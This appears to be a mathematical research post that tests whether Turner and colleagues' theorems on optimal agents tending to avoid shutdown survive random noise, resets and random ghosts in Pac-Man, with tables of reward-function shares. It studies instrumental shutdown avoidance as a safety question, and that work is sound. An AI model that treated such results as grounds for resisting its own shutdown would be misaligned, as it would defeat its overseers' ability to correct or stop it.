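Eventual breakdown is the extreme case. At every step the agent enters ∅ with probability at least ε, and it never leaves. Every policy therefore has the same RSD from every state, with all the agent's time spent in ∅. Each policy earns an average of r, the reward at ∅, so every policy is average-optimal for every reward function. Theorem 6.13 of Turner and colleagues, the general theorem behind their corollary on shutdown, compares sets of RSDs, and here there is only one RSD.

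The agent still has a reason to stay out of shutdown for as long as it can. At any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, it heads for the best of A, B and ∅. It therefore avoids immediate shutdown whenever M, the larger of the rewards at A and B, exceeds r, which again holds for 2/3 of reward functions. An agent in ∅ rather than the better running state loses (M−r)/(1−γ(1−ε)) in total. This is the same loss as for the reversible shutdown, except that a breakdown rather than a restart now ends the difference. With M−r = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the loss approaches 500 as the agent becomes more patient.

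With resets, the average reward is the normalised value of the start state at discount factor 1−ε. A policy is then average-optimal exactly when it is optimal from the start state at that discount factor. With uniform jumps, every state has positive weight, and no policy can exceed the optimal value anywhere, so an average-optimal policy must be optimal at 1−ε in every state. The results for the three-outcome environment are:

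| Disturbance | Long-run time of a policy that heads for A and stays there | Entering shutdown from the start is average-optimal for |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | all in ∅ | all reward functions |
| Reset | 1−ε in A, ε in the start state | 1/3 of reward functions |
| Random jump | 3/4−ε/2 in A, 1/4 in ∅, ε/4 each in B and the start state | 1/3 of reward functions |

Under random jumps, the agent spends a quarter of its time in ∅, however small ε is. A quarter of all jumps land in ∅, and the agent then has to wait there for the next jump.

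Theorem 6.13 covers only part of this table. It requires that one set of RSDs contain a relabelled copy of the other, and that any undominated RSD (one that is strictly best for some reward function) left out of the comparison share no states with those in it. With resets, the theorem applies when both running outcomes are compared with shutdown, because nothing is left out. It doesn't apply when A alone is compared with ∅, because the RSD for B is left out and shares the start state with the other two. With random jumps, a policy that always heads for ∅ spends 1−3ε/4 of its time there. No policy that first moves to a running state spends that much time in any single state, so there is no relabelled copy. The equivalence with a lower discount factor gives the answer in all of these cases without matching RSDs.

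### Results that hold at every discount factor

Turner and colleagues also prove two propositions for every discount rate γ. In the first, state A has at least as much POWER as state B for most reward functions if the visit distributions available from A include a relabelled copy of the undominated ones available from B. The second is similar but concerns actions. Under further conditions on which states each action makes reachable, the action that keeps more options open tends to seek POWER and to be optimal.

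Action-independent noise can make the premises fail, because each visit distribution now includes time spent in and after the states that μ selects, and a relabelling might not preserve this part. The conclusions still hold at every γ below 1 if they hold in the noiseless environment at all discount factors, because the noisy environment at γ has the same optimal policies and the same ranking of states by POWER as the noiseless environment at γ(1−ε).

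Theorems for γ = 1 alone have no such protection, since γ(1−ε) never gets there.

### The cap on patience

However close γ is to 1, γ(1−ε) stays below 1−ε. With ε = 0.001, a perfectly patient agent acts as if its discount factor were 0.999, which is an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. In general, the noise divides the effective horizon by 1+γρ:

| Agent's own horizon (steps) | Horizon it acts on when ε = 0.001 |
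|---|---|
| 100 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 909 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 |

PageRank, Google's original measure of a page's popularity, is a familiar example. It is the long-run share of visits a page receives from an imaginary surfer who follows a random link with probability α, typically 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a page drawn from a fixed distribution. In *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization*, Fercoq, Akian and colleagues (2010) study a webmaster who chooses links to maximise long-run average income from these visits, and show that this is a discounted problem with discount factor α. In their formula, the best average income is 1−α times the average discounted value over the jump distribution. This matches the patience-first limit derived above if α = 1−ε.

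Although the webmaster cares only about the long run, the best links are the ones that are best over an effective horizon of about seven clicks. Fercoq and colleagues rank pages by the mean reward a surfer collects before the next jump. When rewards depend only on the current page, every page the webmaster controls should link to the top-ranked page wherever that is allowed.

For a fixed reward function, the optimal policies eventually become the noiseless Blackwell-optimal ones whether γ goes to 1 first, ε goes to 0 first, or both change together along any path, because γ(1−ε) goes to 1 in every case. The order of the limits still changes the RSDs and the POWER gap.

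### A delayed reward

At a fixed noise level, however, the cap can reverse a choice. This can happen in the three-outcome environment if a corridor of 1,000 states with no reward separates the start from the two running states, while shutdown is still one step away.

Without noise, entering shutdown is worth r per step from the next step on, and walking is worth M per step starting 1,000 steps later. The agent walks if γ^1000 × M exceeds r. If M = 1 and r = 0.5, it walks when γ exceeds about 0.99931, an effective horizon of about 1,440 steps. Every sufficiently patient agent and every average-optimal agent therefore walks.

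With a disturbance probability of 0.001, no agent walks down the corridor. The discount factor that governs the choice stays below 0.999, and 0.999^1000 is 0.368, less than the 0.5 that walking requires. Expected rewards confirm this for eventual breakdown. A perfectly patient agent that walks expects to spend 632 steps in the corridor before it arrives or breaks down, losing 316 units of reward relative to shutdown. It expects to spend 368 steps in the running state, gaining 184 units, so walking is worse than shutdown by 132 units.

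Suppose the rewards at A, B and ∅ are independent and uniform, and let d = (1−ε)^1000 be the probability of 1,000 steps without a disturbance. The most patient agents walk when r is below dM, which has probability dM given M. Since the average of M is 2/3, the walk is worthwhile for a share 2d/3 of reward functions.

| Disturbance probability ε | Chance of 1,000 undisturbed steps | Share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown |
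|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 0.00001 | 0.990 | 0.660 |
| 0.0001 | 0.905 | 0.603 |
| 0.001 | 0.368 | 0.245 |

Once disturbances come more often than about once every 3,500 steps, most reward functions favour immediate shutdown, however patient the agent is. This doesn't contradict the propositions that hold at every discount factor, because their premises already fail in the noiseless environment, where no relabelling of states can make a distant outcome look like a near one. Theorem 6.13 does apply to the noiseless environment, since RSDs don't depend on how long an outcome takes to reach, but its conclusion doesn't carry over to the environment with disturbances.

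### When the cap is harmless

For a single reward function, the cap makes no difference to very patient agents if 1−ε is above the Blackwell discount factor, beyond which the set of optimal policies stops changing. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives a short proof of Blackwell's 1962 theorem behind this result. Under a fixed policy, the value of each state is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor. The values of two policies at a state therefore agree either at every discount factor or at only finitely many. Because there are finitely many policies, their values cross for the last time at some discount factor below 1, and the ranking stays the same above it.

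The position of this last crossing depends on the rewards. In the corridor environment it is at (r/M)^(1/1000) when r is below M, which approaches 1 as r approaches M. No disturbance probability above 0 is harmless for all reward functions, although the share of reward functions affected shrinks with ε, as the last table shows. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a more elaborate construction with one choice between two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other leads through a chain of states. They fit a polynomial to choose rewards along the chain so that the optimal action switches at any chosen discount factors below 1, provided the number of switches is even. The last switch can therefore lie above any cap.

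A common threshold does exist under the assumptions of Grand-Clément and Petrik's general bound. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve on that bound and note that no such bound is possible without restricting rewards and transition probabilities in this way. They also show how to construct bad cases. Given any polynomial with whole-number coefficients and a root between 0 and 1, they build a deterministic environment whose Blackwell discount factor is the largest root in that range. The coefficients become the rewards around a loop that the agent may enter or decline.

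The recipe turns 100x^1000 − 99 into a loop that gives a reward of −99 on entry and 100 a thousand steps later. The polynomial's root corresponds to an effective horizon of about 99,500 steps. An agent enters the loop only if its horizon is longer than that, and if disturbances come more often than about once in 99,500 steps, no amount of patience is enough. Allamigeon and colleagues also show that, even with small rewards, thresholds can approach 1 faster than any power of the number of states. To conclude that rare disturbances are harmless, one therefore also has to know how long the relevant rewards take to arrive.

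### When actions affect the disturbance

The proof works only if the term γεm is the same for every action. If the agent can influence the chance of a disturbance, the term moves inside the maximum and the equivalence fails.

Suppose that shutdown gives no reward, that A gives 1 per step with a breakdown probability of 0.002, and that B gives 0.6 per step with a breakdown probability of 0.001. Without breakdowns, the agent prefers A at every discount factor. With them, it prefers B once its effective horizon exceeds about 2,000 steps, since an expected 1,000 steps at 0.6 give more total reward than 500 steps at 1. No single lower discount factor can reproduce this switch, but discount factors that vary with the state can, using 0.998γ in A and 0.999γ in B. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) provides a general framework in which the discount may depend on the state,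 the action and the next state.

Rathnam and colleagues' result has the same limitation. In their setting, ε is the weight of prior assumptions relative to data, and the equivalence is exact only with equal amounts of data throughout. Actions tried less often than others have a higher ε, so a single lower discount factor no longer describes the effect.

The equivalence also fails if resets affect only running agents, because an agent can then avoid them by shutting down. This may well be the more realistic assumption, since operators who restart a running system need not switch on one that is off. Shutdown is then permanent, while a reset only delays a running agent until it gets back to A or B. When M−r = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the loss from shutdown keeps growing with the horizon instead of leveling off at 500, and it reaches about 500,000 at a million steps.

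Influence over where resets send the agent matters for a similar reason. The constant k is γρ times the average noiseless value over μ, so for a patient agent it makes up most of the total value. As long as μ is fixed, no choice can change k, so it doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. Now suppose the agent can permanently change its restart state to one worth 10 units more in the noiseless environment at γ'. With ε = 0.001 and a horizon of a million steps, ρ is 1,000 and the change is worth about 10,000 units.

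## Running outcomes that chance mixes together

With rare restarts and breakdowns, avoiding shutdown stayed optimal for about two thirds of reward functions at every discount factor below 1, as long as the running states were one step away. That share falls when noise also determines which running state the agent is in.

### One choice, followed by luck

Suppose the agent chooses A, B or ∅ once, in the start state, and has no choices afterwards. Shutdown is permanent. In A and B, noise moves the agent to the other running state with probability ε per step, as in the two-state chain.

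Write w for the discounted share of time that the agent spends in the running state it chose. For γ close to 1 this is (1+ρ)/(1+2ρ), where ρ is again the horizon ratio. If M is the larger of the rewards at A and B and m the smaller, entering the better state is worth wM + (1−w)m per step, and shutdown is worth r. Since r is uniform between 0 and 1, it lies below any number v in that range with probability v. The share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is therefore the average of wM + (1−w)m. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so

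share = (2/3)w + (1/3)(1−w) = (1+w)/3.

In the noise-first order, w is 1 and the share is 2/3. In the patience-first order, w and the share are both 1/2, so a coin toss would predict the agent's first move equally well.

The reward lost during a temporary shutdown did not affect average reward. Here shutdown is permanent, so the reward difference between running and shutdown accumulates at every step, and the share is also 1/2 for Blackwell-optimal policies.

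### Counting placements

The theorems of Turner and colleagues are about the ways each reward function's own rewards can be placed on the outcomes, not about an average over reward functions. With rewards 0, 0.6 and 1 and no noise, shutdown is optimal only if the 1 is at ∅, which is true of a third of the placements. After full mixing, running yields the average of the rewards at A and B. Shutdown is then better if 1 is at ∅, where running yields 0.3, and also if 0.6 is at ∅, where running yields 0.5. Two thirds of the placements now favour shutdown, whereas two thirds favoured running without noise.

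Only the placement with 0.6 at ∅ switches from favoring running to favoring ∅. Under that placement, running is worth w, which drops below 0.6 when ρ exceeds 2. If the escape probability is one in a million, the switch requires an effective horizon of more than two million steps.

The same reasoning works for any three different rewards. Shutdown is better when the highest reward is at ∅, and running is better when the lowest is there. When the middle reward is at ∅, the answer depends on its position q between the other two, measured from 0 at the lowest to 1 at the highest. Running is then better exactly when q is below w. Two of the three placements therefore favour running if q is below w, and only one does if q is above it. If the rewards are three independent uniform draws, q is also uniform, so it is below w with probability w. The average share of placements that favour running is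 then (2/3)w + (1/3)(1−w), which agrees with the direct calculation.

| Horizon ratio ρ | Time in the chosen state, w | Reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown | Reward triples with most placements favouring shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.663 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.508 | 0.476 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.498 |

Without noise, every triple has a majority of placements against shutdown. With any noise, this is false for some triples, and for a very patient agent it is false for nearly half of them. Theorem 6.13 of Turner and colleagues does not apply to the noisy environment because only two RSDs are available from the start state, and no relabelling of states turns one into the other. One RSD splits the agent's time equally between A and B, and the other puts all of it in ∅.

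The share of 1/2 after full mixing depends on the symmetry of the uniform distribution. Without noise, the share is 2/3 for any continuous distribution from which the three rewards are drawn independently. Suppose that each reward is the square of a uniform draw, so that most rewards are low and a few are high. After full mixing, the probability that r is below the average of the other two is then 0.541, which is the mean distance from a corner of the unit square to a random point in it (0.765) divided by √2. If each reward is instead 1 minus such a square, so that most rewards are high and a few are low, the share is 0.459, and a majority of reward functions favour shutdown.

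Adding more running states does not restore the tendency to avoid shutdown. With 99 running states and no noise, 99% of reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. If noise moves the agent to a random other running state with probability ε, the share is 74% at ρ = 1. The share approaches 50% for very patient agents, because the average of 99 uniform rewards has mean 1/2, as does the reward at ∅. Counting options overstates the tendency most when the agent has many options but can't stay in the one it chooses.

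### Returning by choice

A running agent now aims for A or B at every step, and noise sends it to the other state with probability ε. The agent can still enter ∅ only from the start.

An agent that always aims for its preferred state is there with probability 1−ε at every step, wherever it was before. The formula (1+w)/3 still applies, with w = 1−ε, and gives a share of (2−ε)/3. This share is the same at every discount factor, so both orders of limits give 2/3. With ε = 0.001, the agent spends 99.9% of its time in its preferred state, whereas a very patient agent without control spends half its time there.

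Noise nonetheless merges some recurrent classes. If the agent's policy is to stay put, A and B are separate classes without noise but a single class with it, so the disturbance is singular. If its policy is to always aim for A, there is one recurrent class with or without noise, so the disturbance is regular. The agent keeps its options because each reward function has some near-optimal policy under which the disturbance is regular.

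A simple formula covers both environments. Suppose that noise removes the agent from its preferred state with probability ε per step and that it needs T steps on average to get back. It then spends 1/ε steps there for every T steps elsewhere, so its long-run share of time in the preferred state is

1/(1+εT).

When an agent returns by choice, T barely depends on ε, so the share goes to 1 as the noise vanishes. But an agent that returns by luck has to wait for the same kind of rare event that displaced it, so its T is 1/ε and the share is 1/2 however small ε is.

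At a fixed noise level, an agent that can return to its preferred state may still spend much of its time elsewhere. With ε = 0.001, the agent spends 99% of its time in that state if the way back takes 10 steps, but only half if it takes 1,000, the same as if it returned by luck.

Control also changes the POWER of A and B. Without control, each of A, B and ∅ offers a single future, and with independent uniform rewards each has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount factor. With control, A and B have a POWER of (2−ε)/3, again at every discount factor, while ∅ stays at 1/2. In the uncontrolled environment without noise, running is therefore better under two thirds of reward functions even though all three states have the same POWER.

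Control helps only if the policy uses it. Without noise, a policy that enters A and stays there collects the full reward at A, whatever it would have done in B. With noise, the agent can end up in B, so what the policy does there matters too. If it also stays in B, a patient agent gets the average of the two rewards. A policy chosen only because it is optimal from the start state in the noiseless environment may do this, since the agent never visits B without noise.

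### Several escape times

In real systems, some disturbances may be much rarer than others. To model this, we can add two slower links to the example of the agent without control. From either running state, noise shuts the agent down with probability ε². From ∅, noise restarts it with probability ε³, in A or B with equal probability. With ε = 0.001, escape takes about a thousand steps through the original links, a million through shutdown and a billion through restart.

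Both running states lead to ∅ at the same rate, so the movement between running and shutdown is a two-state chain of its own. An agent that starts in A or B has a discounted share of time in ∅ of

γε²/(1−γ+γ(ε²+ε³)).

The discounted difference between its time in the chosen running state and its time in the other one is (1−γ)/(1−γ+γ(2ε+ε²)). These two quantities determine the whole distribution:

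| Effective horizon (steps) | Starting in A | Starting in B | Starting in ∅ | Distinct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% A | 99% B | over 99.9% ∅ | 3 |
| 30,000 | 49% A, 48% B, 3% ∅ | 48% A, 49% B, 3% ∅ | over 99.9% ∅ | 2 |
| 30 million | 97% ∅ | 97% ∅ | 99.9% ∅ | 1 |
| 30 billion | 99.9% ∅ | 99.9% ∅ | 99.9% ∅ | 1 |

A and B merge when the horizon passes a thousand steps, and running and shutdown merge when it passes a million. Extending the horizon past a billion steps changes very little, because by then the agent spends nearly all its time in ∅ wherever it starts.

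In the patience-first order, the long-run share of time in ∅ is ε²/(ε²+ε³) = 1/(1+ε), which goes to 1 as ε goes to 0. This share doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. With ε = 0.001, a period of running lasts a million steps on average and a shutdown lasts a billion, so the agent is shut down for almost all of the long run, even if ∅ has the lowest reward. Every first move leads to the same RSD, so all of them are average-optimal.

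The choice still affects total reward. Averaged over A and B, starting in the running group rather than ∅ changes total reward by the difference between the mean running reward and r, multiplied by 1/(1−γ+γ(ε²+ε³)). For a very patient agent, that factor is about 999,000 steps. The share of reward functions that favour initially avoiding shutdown therefore remains very close to 1/2, as it was before the slower links were added.

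The outcome that dominates the long run depends on the relative sizes of probabilities that are all close to zero. If restarts had probability ε instead of ε³, the agent would be running almost all the time. If restarts and shutdowns both had probability ε², it would be running half the time. If the two probabilities go to zero with no fixed relation between them, the share of time it spends running need not converge. Someone who watched the system for 10,000 steps probably could not tell which case applies.

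### The limit control problem

Control theorists have studied decision problems of this kind since at least the 1980s, with applications such as hydroelectric dams and queues in computer systems. Bielecki and Filar (1991), in *Singularly perturbed Markov control problem*, formulated what they call the limit Markov control problem, which is to find the policy with the highest long-run average reward in the limit as ε goes to 0. This problem uses the patience-first order, since the long-run average is taken before the noise vanishes.

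Its classical version makes strong assumptions. Abbad, Filar and Bielecki, in *Algorithms for singularly perturbed limiting average Markov control problems*, assume that the noiseless system consists of separate irreducible processes, groups of states within which the system can get from any state to any other. The disturbance then joins all the groups into one irreducible process.

*Aggregation-Disaggregation Algorithm for E2-Singularly Perturbed Limiting Average Markov Control Problems* (Abbad and Filar, 1991) extends this to two escape times. Disturbances of order ε join the original groups into fewer, larger ones, and disturbances of order ε² join those into one. In the paper's four-state example, the original groups are state 1, state 2, and states 3 and 4 together. These three groups become two and then one, much like A, B and ∅ above. Abbad and Filar also account for an indirect effect,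 in which two disturbances of order ε can together move the system between groups. This has a probability of order ε², so it matters as much as a single disturbance of that order.

The assumptions exclude several environments discussed here. Each group must be irreducible under every stationary policy, but an agent that can choose to stay in A or B can split the running group in two. The assumptions also exclude the start state, because the agent never returns to it. They exclude the restart of order ε³ because Abbad and Filar require disturbances up to order ε² to connect everything in both directions.

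### Why the noiseless optimum can mislead

An example that satisfies the assumptions shows how badly an agent can do by planning as if there were no noise. State A has two modes. Fast mode gives a reward of 1 per step, and noise moves the agent to B with probability 10ε. Careful mode gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and noise moves the agent to B with probability ε. B gives no reward, and noise returns the agent to A with probability ε.

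Without noise, fast mode gives the highest average reward from A. With noise, an agent in fast mode spends 1/11 of its time in A and averages 0.091, while an agent in careful mode spends half its time there and averages 0.45. The policy that is optimal without noise therefore earns about a fifth of what is achievable with noise. Making the noise rarer does not change this, because the averages are the same for every ε small enough to give valid probabilities.

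Writing the problem as a linear program shows where the mistake comes from. Let f and c be the long-run shares of time in A in fast and careful mode, and b the share in B. The agent maximises f + 0.9c. The shares add up to 1, and departures from A must balance returns:

ε(10f + c) = εb.

With any noise (ε > 0), we can divide the equation by ε to get 10f + c = b. Without noise (ε = 0), the equation becomes 0 = 0, so this constraint disappears and f = 1 becomes possible.

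*Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues, 2016) proves a general result of this type. If the constraints of a linear program depend on a small parameter ε, then under mild conditions any limit of optimal solutions as ε goes to 0 satisfies the original constraints and also a second set, obtained by collecting the first-order terms in ε. In the example, the second set contains the equation 10f + c = b.

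Solving the limit problem directly is laborious when there are many states, because each action in the reduced problem is a complete policy for a whole group. Abbad and Filar use an algorithm that avoids listing these policies. It first solves a small linear system, with one unknown per final group, to find the relative value of being in each group. It then adds the value of where disturbances lead to each action's reward, and uses these adjusted rewards to improve the policy inside the groups. It repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

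In the example, A and B are the groups. Exit rates are measured in units of ε, and y is the advantage of being in A over being in B, multiplied by ε. The algorithm starts with fast mode, for which the average reward g satisfies 1 − 10y = g in A and y = g in B, so y = 1/11. The adjusted reward of fast mode is 1 − 10/11 = 0.09, and that of careful mode is 0.9 − 1/11 = 0.81, so the algorithm switches to careful mode. The equations become 0.9 − y = g and y = g, which give y = 0.45. Fast mode now has an adjusted reward of −3.5, compared with 0.45 for careful mode, so the algorithm stops. At ε = 0.000001, being in A is worth 450,000 units more than being in B, far more than the extra 0.1 per step from fast mode.

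### Policies that are optimal at every small noise level

A policy that solves the limit problem can be slightly suboptimal when ε is positive. Suppose noise sometimes moves an agent from a state with reward 1 to a state with reward 0, and the agent returns after one step. The agent can use a safeguard that halves how often this happens and doesn't otherwise affect its reward. With or without the safeguard, the average reward approaches 1 as the noise vanishes, so both policies solve the limit problem. But for every positive ε, only the policy with the safeguard is optimal.

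*Asymptotic linear programming and policy improvement for singularly perturbed Markov decision processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and Filar, 1999) gives algorithms that find a policy optimal for all sufficiently small ε. The algorithms require no assumptions about the underlying recurrent classes, so they can handle agents that choose whether to stay or return. They build on Jeroslow's asymptotic linear programming, which solves a linear program for all small values of a parameter at once.

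Such a policy exists for much the same reason that a Blackwell-optimal policy does. If transition probabilities depend linearly on ε, each policy's average reward is a ratio of two polynomials in ε, rather than in the discount factor, so the ranking of policies stops changing once ε is small enough.

How small ε must be to count as "sufficiently small" again depends on the environment. Suppose that the safeguard in the last example prevents all displacements but reduces the reward by 0.001 per step. Without it the agent averages 1/(1+ε), and with it 0.999. Going without the safeguard is therefore optimal only when ε is below about 0.001. If displacements happen once in a hundred steps, the agent should use the safeguard.

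### Patience as a second perturbation

Letting the discount factor approach 1 is itself a singular perturbation. Avrachenkov and colleagues note in their survey that the matrix I − γP, which determines discounted values, changes rank at γ = 1. The later work on linear programs confirms Altman's 2006 conjecture that the discounted and average-reward programs are related by a singular perturbation. A very patient agent in a slightly noisy environment is therefore subject to two singular perturbations at once, and the theory of either one alone does not determine their relative speed.

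Abbad and El bahja perturb the transition probabilities and the discount factor together in *Policy Improvement Algorithm for Singularly Perturbed Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. They too assume that the system splits into a finite number of separate irreducible processes, and formulate a limit control problem for the system.

In the example with two modes, the joint limit is simple to calculate. Let ε and 1−γ go to 0 with a fixed horizon ratio ρ = ε/(1−γ). Starting in A, fast mode is worth (1+ρ)/(1+11ρ) per step and careful mode 0.9(1+ρ)/(1+2ρ):

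| Horizon ratio ρ | Fast mode | Careful mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.910 | 0.891 |
| 0.1 | 0.524 | 0.825 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.452 |

The top row shows the noiseless problem, and the values approach those of the limit control problem as ρ grows. Careful mode becomes better at ρ ≈ 0.013, which is an effective horizon of about 12,700 steps when ε is one in a million. Because ρ is calculated from careful mode's exit probability, a small value doesn't always mean that the agent can mostly ignore the noise. Fast mode's exit probability is ten times as high, so when ρ is 0.1, the horizon ratio for fast mode is already 1. Whether an agent's horizon is short therefore depends on the escape time of the policy it would actually follow.

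## Pac-Man with a randomly moving ghost

Turner and colleagues base their conclusion about shutdown on Corollary 6.14, which they also apply to the video game Pac-Man. In the game, the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. They keep the game's rules but drop its score, and ask which moves are optimal as the reward function varies.

Death leads to a terminal "game over" state that shows the final configuration. Each final screen is therefore a separate outcome with its own reward. In the example, Pac-Man dies immediately if he moves left, but can reach thousands of other outcomes if he doesn't. The corollary then implies that not moving left is average-optimal for most reward functions.

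### The missing copy

Ofer, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued that this conclusion depends on the ghosts moving predictably. Ofer made the argument after the paper's June 2021 revision, and again in comments on *From single choice to successive choices*, a post about extending the theorems to sequences of decisions.

Suppose that at least one ghost always moves at random. If Pac-Man dies now, he enters a single game-over state and stays there, so the only RSD available from that state assigns all of the time to it. The theorems require the RSDs available to a surviving Pac-Man to include a relabelled copy of this one. Relabelling changes which state gets which share of time but not the size of the shares, so the copy must also assign all of the time to a single state.

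A surviving Pac-Man can't guarantee which screen it will end on, because the ghost's position is part of the state and the ghost will make more random moves before the game ends. Any policy therefore has some chance of ending on each of several screens. Its RSD is spread over those screens, and no relabelling can concentrate it on one. Ofer thought a similar argument also defeats the two propositions that hold at every discount factor.

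Ofer says the objection doesn't apply to the original game because of an "arbitrary quirk". The ghosts move at random only while they are blue, and blue ghosts can't kill. Since the corollary requires only one other state where the agent could stay forever, a single predictable route to a later death is enough to satisfy it.

Ofer's comments on *From single choice to successive choices* also contain a simpler example. One action causes immediate death with probability 0.7515746, and no transition after the other action has that exact probability. The theorems therefore can't be used to compare the two actions, however many options the second one leaves open. Ofer concluded that the theorems almost never apply in stochastic environments, where chance affects the transitions.

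Theorem 6.13 can still apply when every transition is random. It does in the environment where every state has the same small chance of a reset to the start, if both running outcomes are compared with shutdown. Those resets affect all outcomes alike, whereas a ghost moving randomly in a maze generally doesn't.

### Turner's reply

Turner answered that environments which almost have the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. In the sketch that Ofer quotes, rewards are uniform, and the probability that an action is optimal should be Lipschitz continuous in the available visit distributions. A small change in those distributions should then change the probability by at most a proportional amount. If an action is optimal for nearly all reward functions in the symmetric environment, it should also be optimal for most of them in a slightly different one.

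Turner offered this as a quick sketch and promised to say more later. Ofer replied that the passage was about missing symmetries in general and didn't mention randomness. When Turner pointed to the paper itself, Ofer found only a remark that randomly generated environments are unlikely to satisfy the theorems' conditions. That remark doesn't address random transitions, because a randomly generated environment can have completely predictable ones. The final version, which Turner and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, contains the warning about irregular randomness mentioned earlier, but no proof for the almost symmetric case.

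The sketch gives the right answer for the awkward probability. Suppose the agent has three actions. The first leads to ∅ with probability 0.7515746 and otherwise to C, the second leads to D with probability 0.75 and otherwise to E, and the third always leads to F. The agent stays in whichever state it reaches, and the rewards of the five states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

If the first probability were exactly 0.75, swapping ∅ with D and C with E would turn one gamble into the other, and Theorem 6.13 would apply. The risky action would then be optimal for 31.6% of reward functions, which is half the average value of the better of two such gambles (0.631). At 0.7515746, the theorem no longer applies, but the value of the risky action shifts by only 0.0015746/3 on average, and the probability density of the best alternative's value never exceeds 11/6. The shift can therefore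 change whether the risky action is optimal for fewer than 0.1% of reward functions.

### Control over the ending

A ghost that always moves at random is a much larger change. If Pac-Man had no influence over how the game ends, and 100 final screens were equally likely, surviving would give him the average of 100 rewards. Immediate death would then be optimal for half of all reward functions. The RSD of a predictable ending differs from this uniform distribution by 1.98 out of a possible 2, so "almost symmetric" is a poor description.

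Usually, however, Pac-Man has some influence, and an average-optimal agent loses nothing by waiting. In a simplified game, the random ghost is equally likely to be at any of 100 places at each step, regardless of where it was before. Pac-Man can end the game by stepping into a second ghost that never moves, and the final screen shows where the random ghost was. If he waits instead, something else in the maze catches him with probability κ per step, which leads to one of 100 other screens.

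If κ is 0, Pac-Man can wait until the random ghost is exactly where he wants it and then end the game. He reaches his chosen screen with certainty, so the required copy exists even though the ghost moves at random. Ofer's argument therefore also needs the assumption that Pac-Man can't evade capture for as long as he likes, which seems reasonable in a maze with several ghosts.

If κ is above 0, the chance of reaching one chosen screen is 1/(1+99κ), and no exact copy exists. Pac-Man can still do well by accepting any of several good screens. If he accepts the best k of the 100, he reaches one of them with probability h/(h+(1−h)κ), where h = k/100, and their average reward is 1−(k+1)/202. If he is caught first, he gets 1/2 on average. Because the reward for immediate death is uniform, the average value of surviving equals the share of reward functions under which surviving is better. The table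 uses the best k for each κ. The last column is a lower bound, because a policy that also accounts for the other 100 screens can do better.

| Chance of capture per step, κ | Chance of reaching one chosen screen | Screens accepted, k | Reward functions that favour surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | at least 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.910 | 3 | at least 0.965 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 9 | at least 0.909 |
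| 0.1 | 0.092 | 24 | at least 0.785 |

These results are for average reward, with no discounting. The exact symmetry holds only in the first row, but a large majority of reward functions still favour survival in the others. Turner's conclusion is right for this game because Pac-Man can choose among endings, and closeness to a symmetric game has little to do with it.

The result also depends on treating every final screen as a different outcome. If all deaths led to one shared state and the ghosts were certain to catch Pac-Man eventually, every policy would have the same RSD, as with the unavoidable breakdowns discussed earlier. *From single choice to successive choices* similarly notes that average-optimal policies that aim for a shared death state can reach it by any route, so an agent that prefers death has no reason to die immediately.

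### How many preferences can change at a fixed discount factor

For discount factors below 1, Turner's sketch can be turned into a definite bound. Suppose game over, or shutdown, is permanent without noise, and noise changes each row of the transition matrix by at most 2ε under every action. Then, by the earlier bound on visit distributions, the normalised value of any policy changes by at most γρ, where ρ is again the horizon ratio. The best value available after each first move also changes by at most γρ.

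Let r be the reward in the terminal state after the fatal move, and V the best normalised value available after surviving the first step. Without noise, the two first moves differ in value by γ(V−r). Noise can change each value by up to γρ, so it can reverse the preference only if V and r are within 2ρ of each other. If r is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of V, the chance of this is at most 4ρ. At ρ = 0.01, noise can reverse the preference for at most 4% of reward functions.

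In the three-outcome environment, V is M, the larger of the rewards at A and B. The difference M−r has density 1−x² at a positive value x and (1−y)² at a negative value −y. Integrating both up to 2ρ gives

share within reach of the noise = 4ρ − 4ρ²,

for ρ up to 1/2. This confirms the bound and gives 3.96% at ρ = 0.01. Only preferences against shutdown with M−r below 2ρ can turn into preferences for it, so at least 2/3 − 2ρ + 8ρ³/3 of reward functions must still favour avoiding shutdown. The last column compares this guarantee with the environment in which the agent chooses once and noise then moves it between A and B.

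| Horizon ratio ρ | Preferences that could change, at most | Share avoiding shutdown, guaranteed | Share avoiding shutdown when A and B mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.665 | 0.666 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.647 | 0.663 |
| 0.05 | 0.190 | 0.567 | 0.652 |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.469 | 0.639 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.583 |

At ρ = 0.01, mixing changes about 0.33% of preferences, a twelfth of what the bound allows. The bound is loose because it assumes, for every reward function, that noise harms the preferred option as much as possible and helps the other option by the same amount. It guarantees a majority against shutdown only up to ρ ≈ 0.084, where the effective horizon is about a twelfth of the escape time.

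### What happens to smoothness at γ = 1

Turner's sketch is an argument from visit distributions to the probability that an action is optimal. Applying it to an environment with slightly different rules also requires knowing that the visit distributions have changed only slightly. The bound above guarantees this for short horizons, but it becomes infinite at γ = 1, where another argument is needed.

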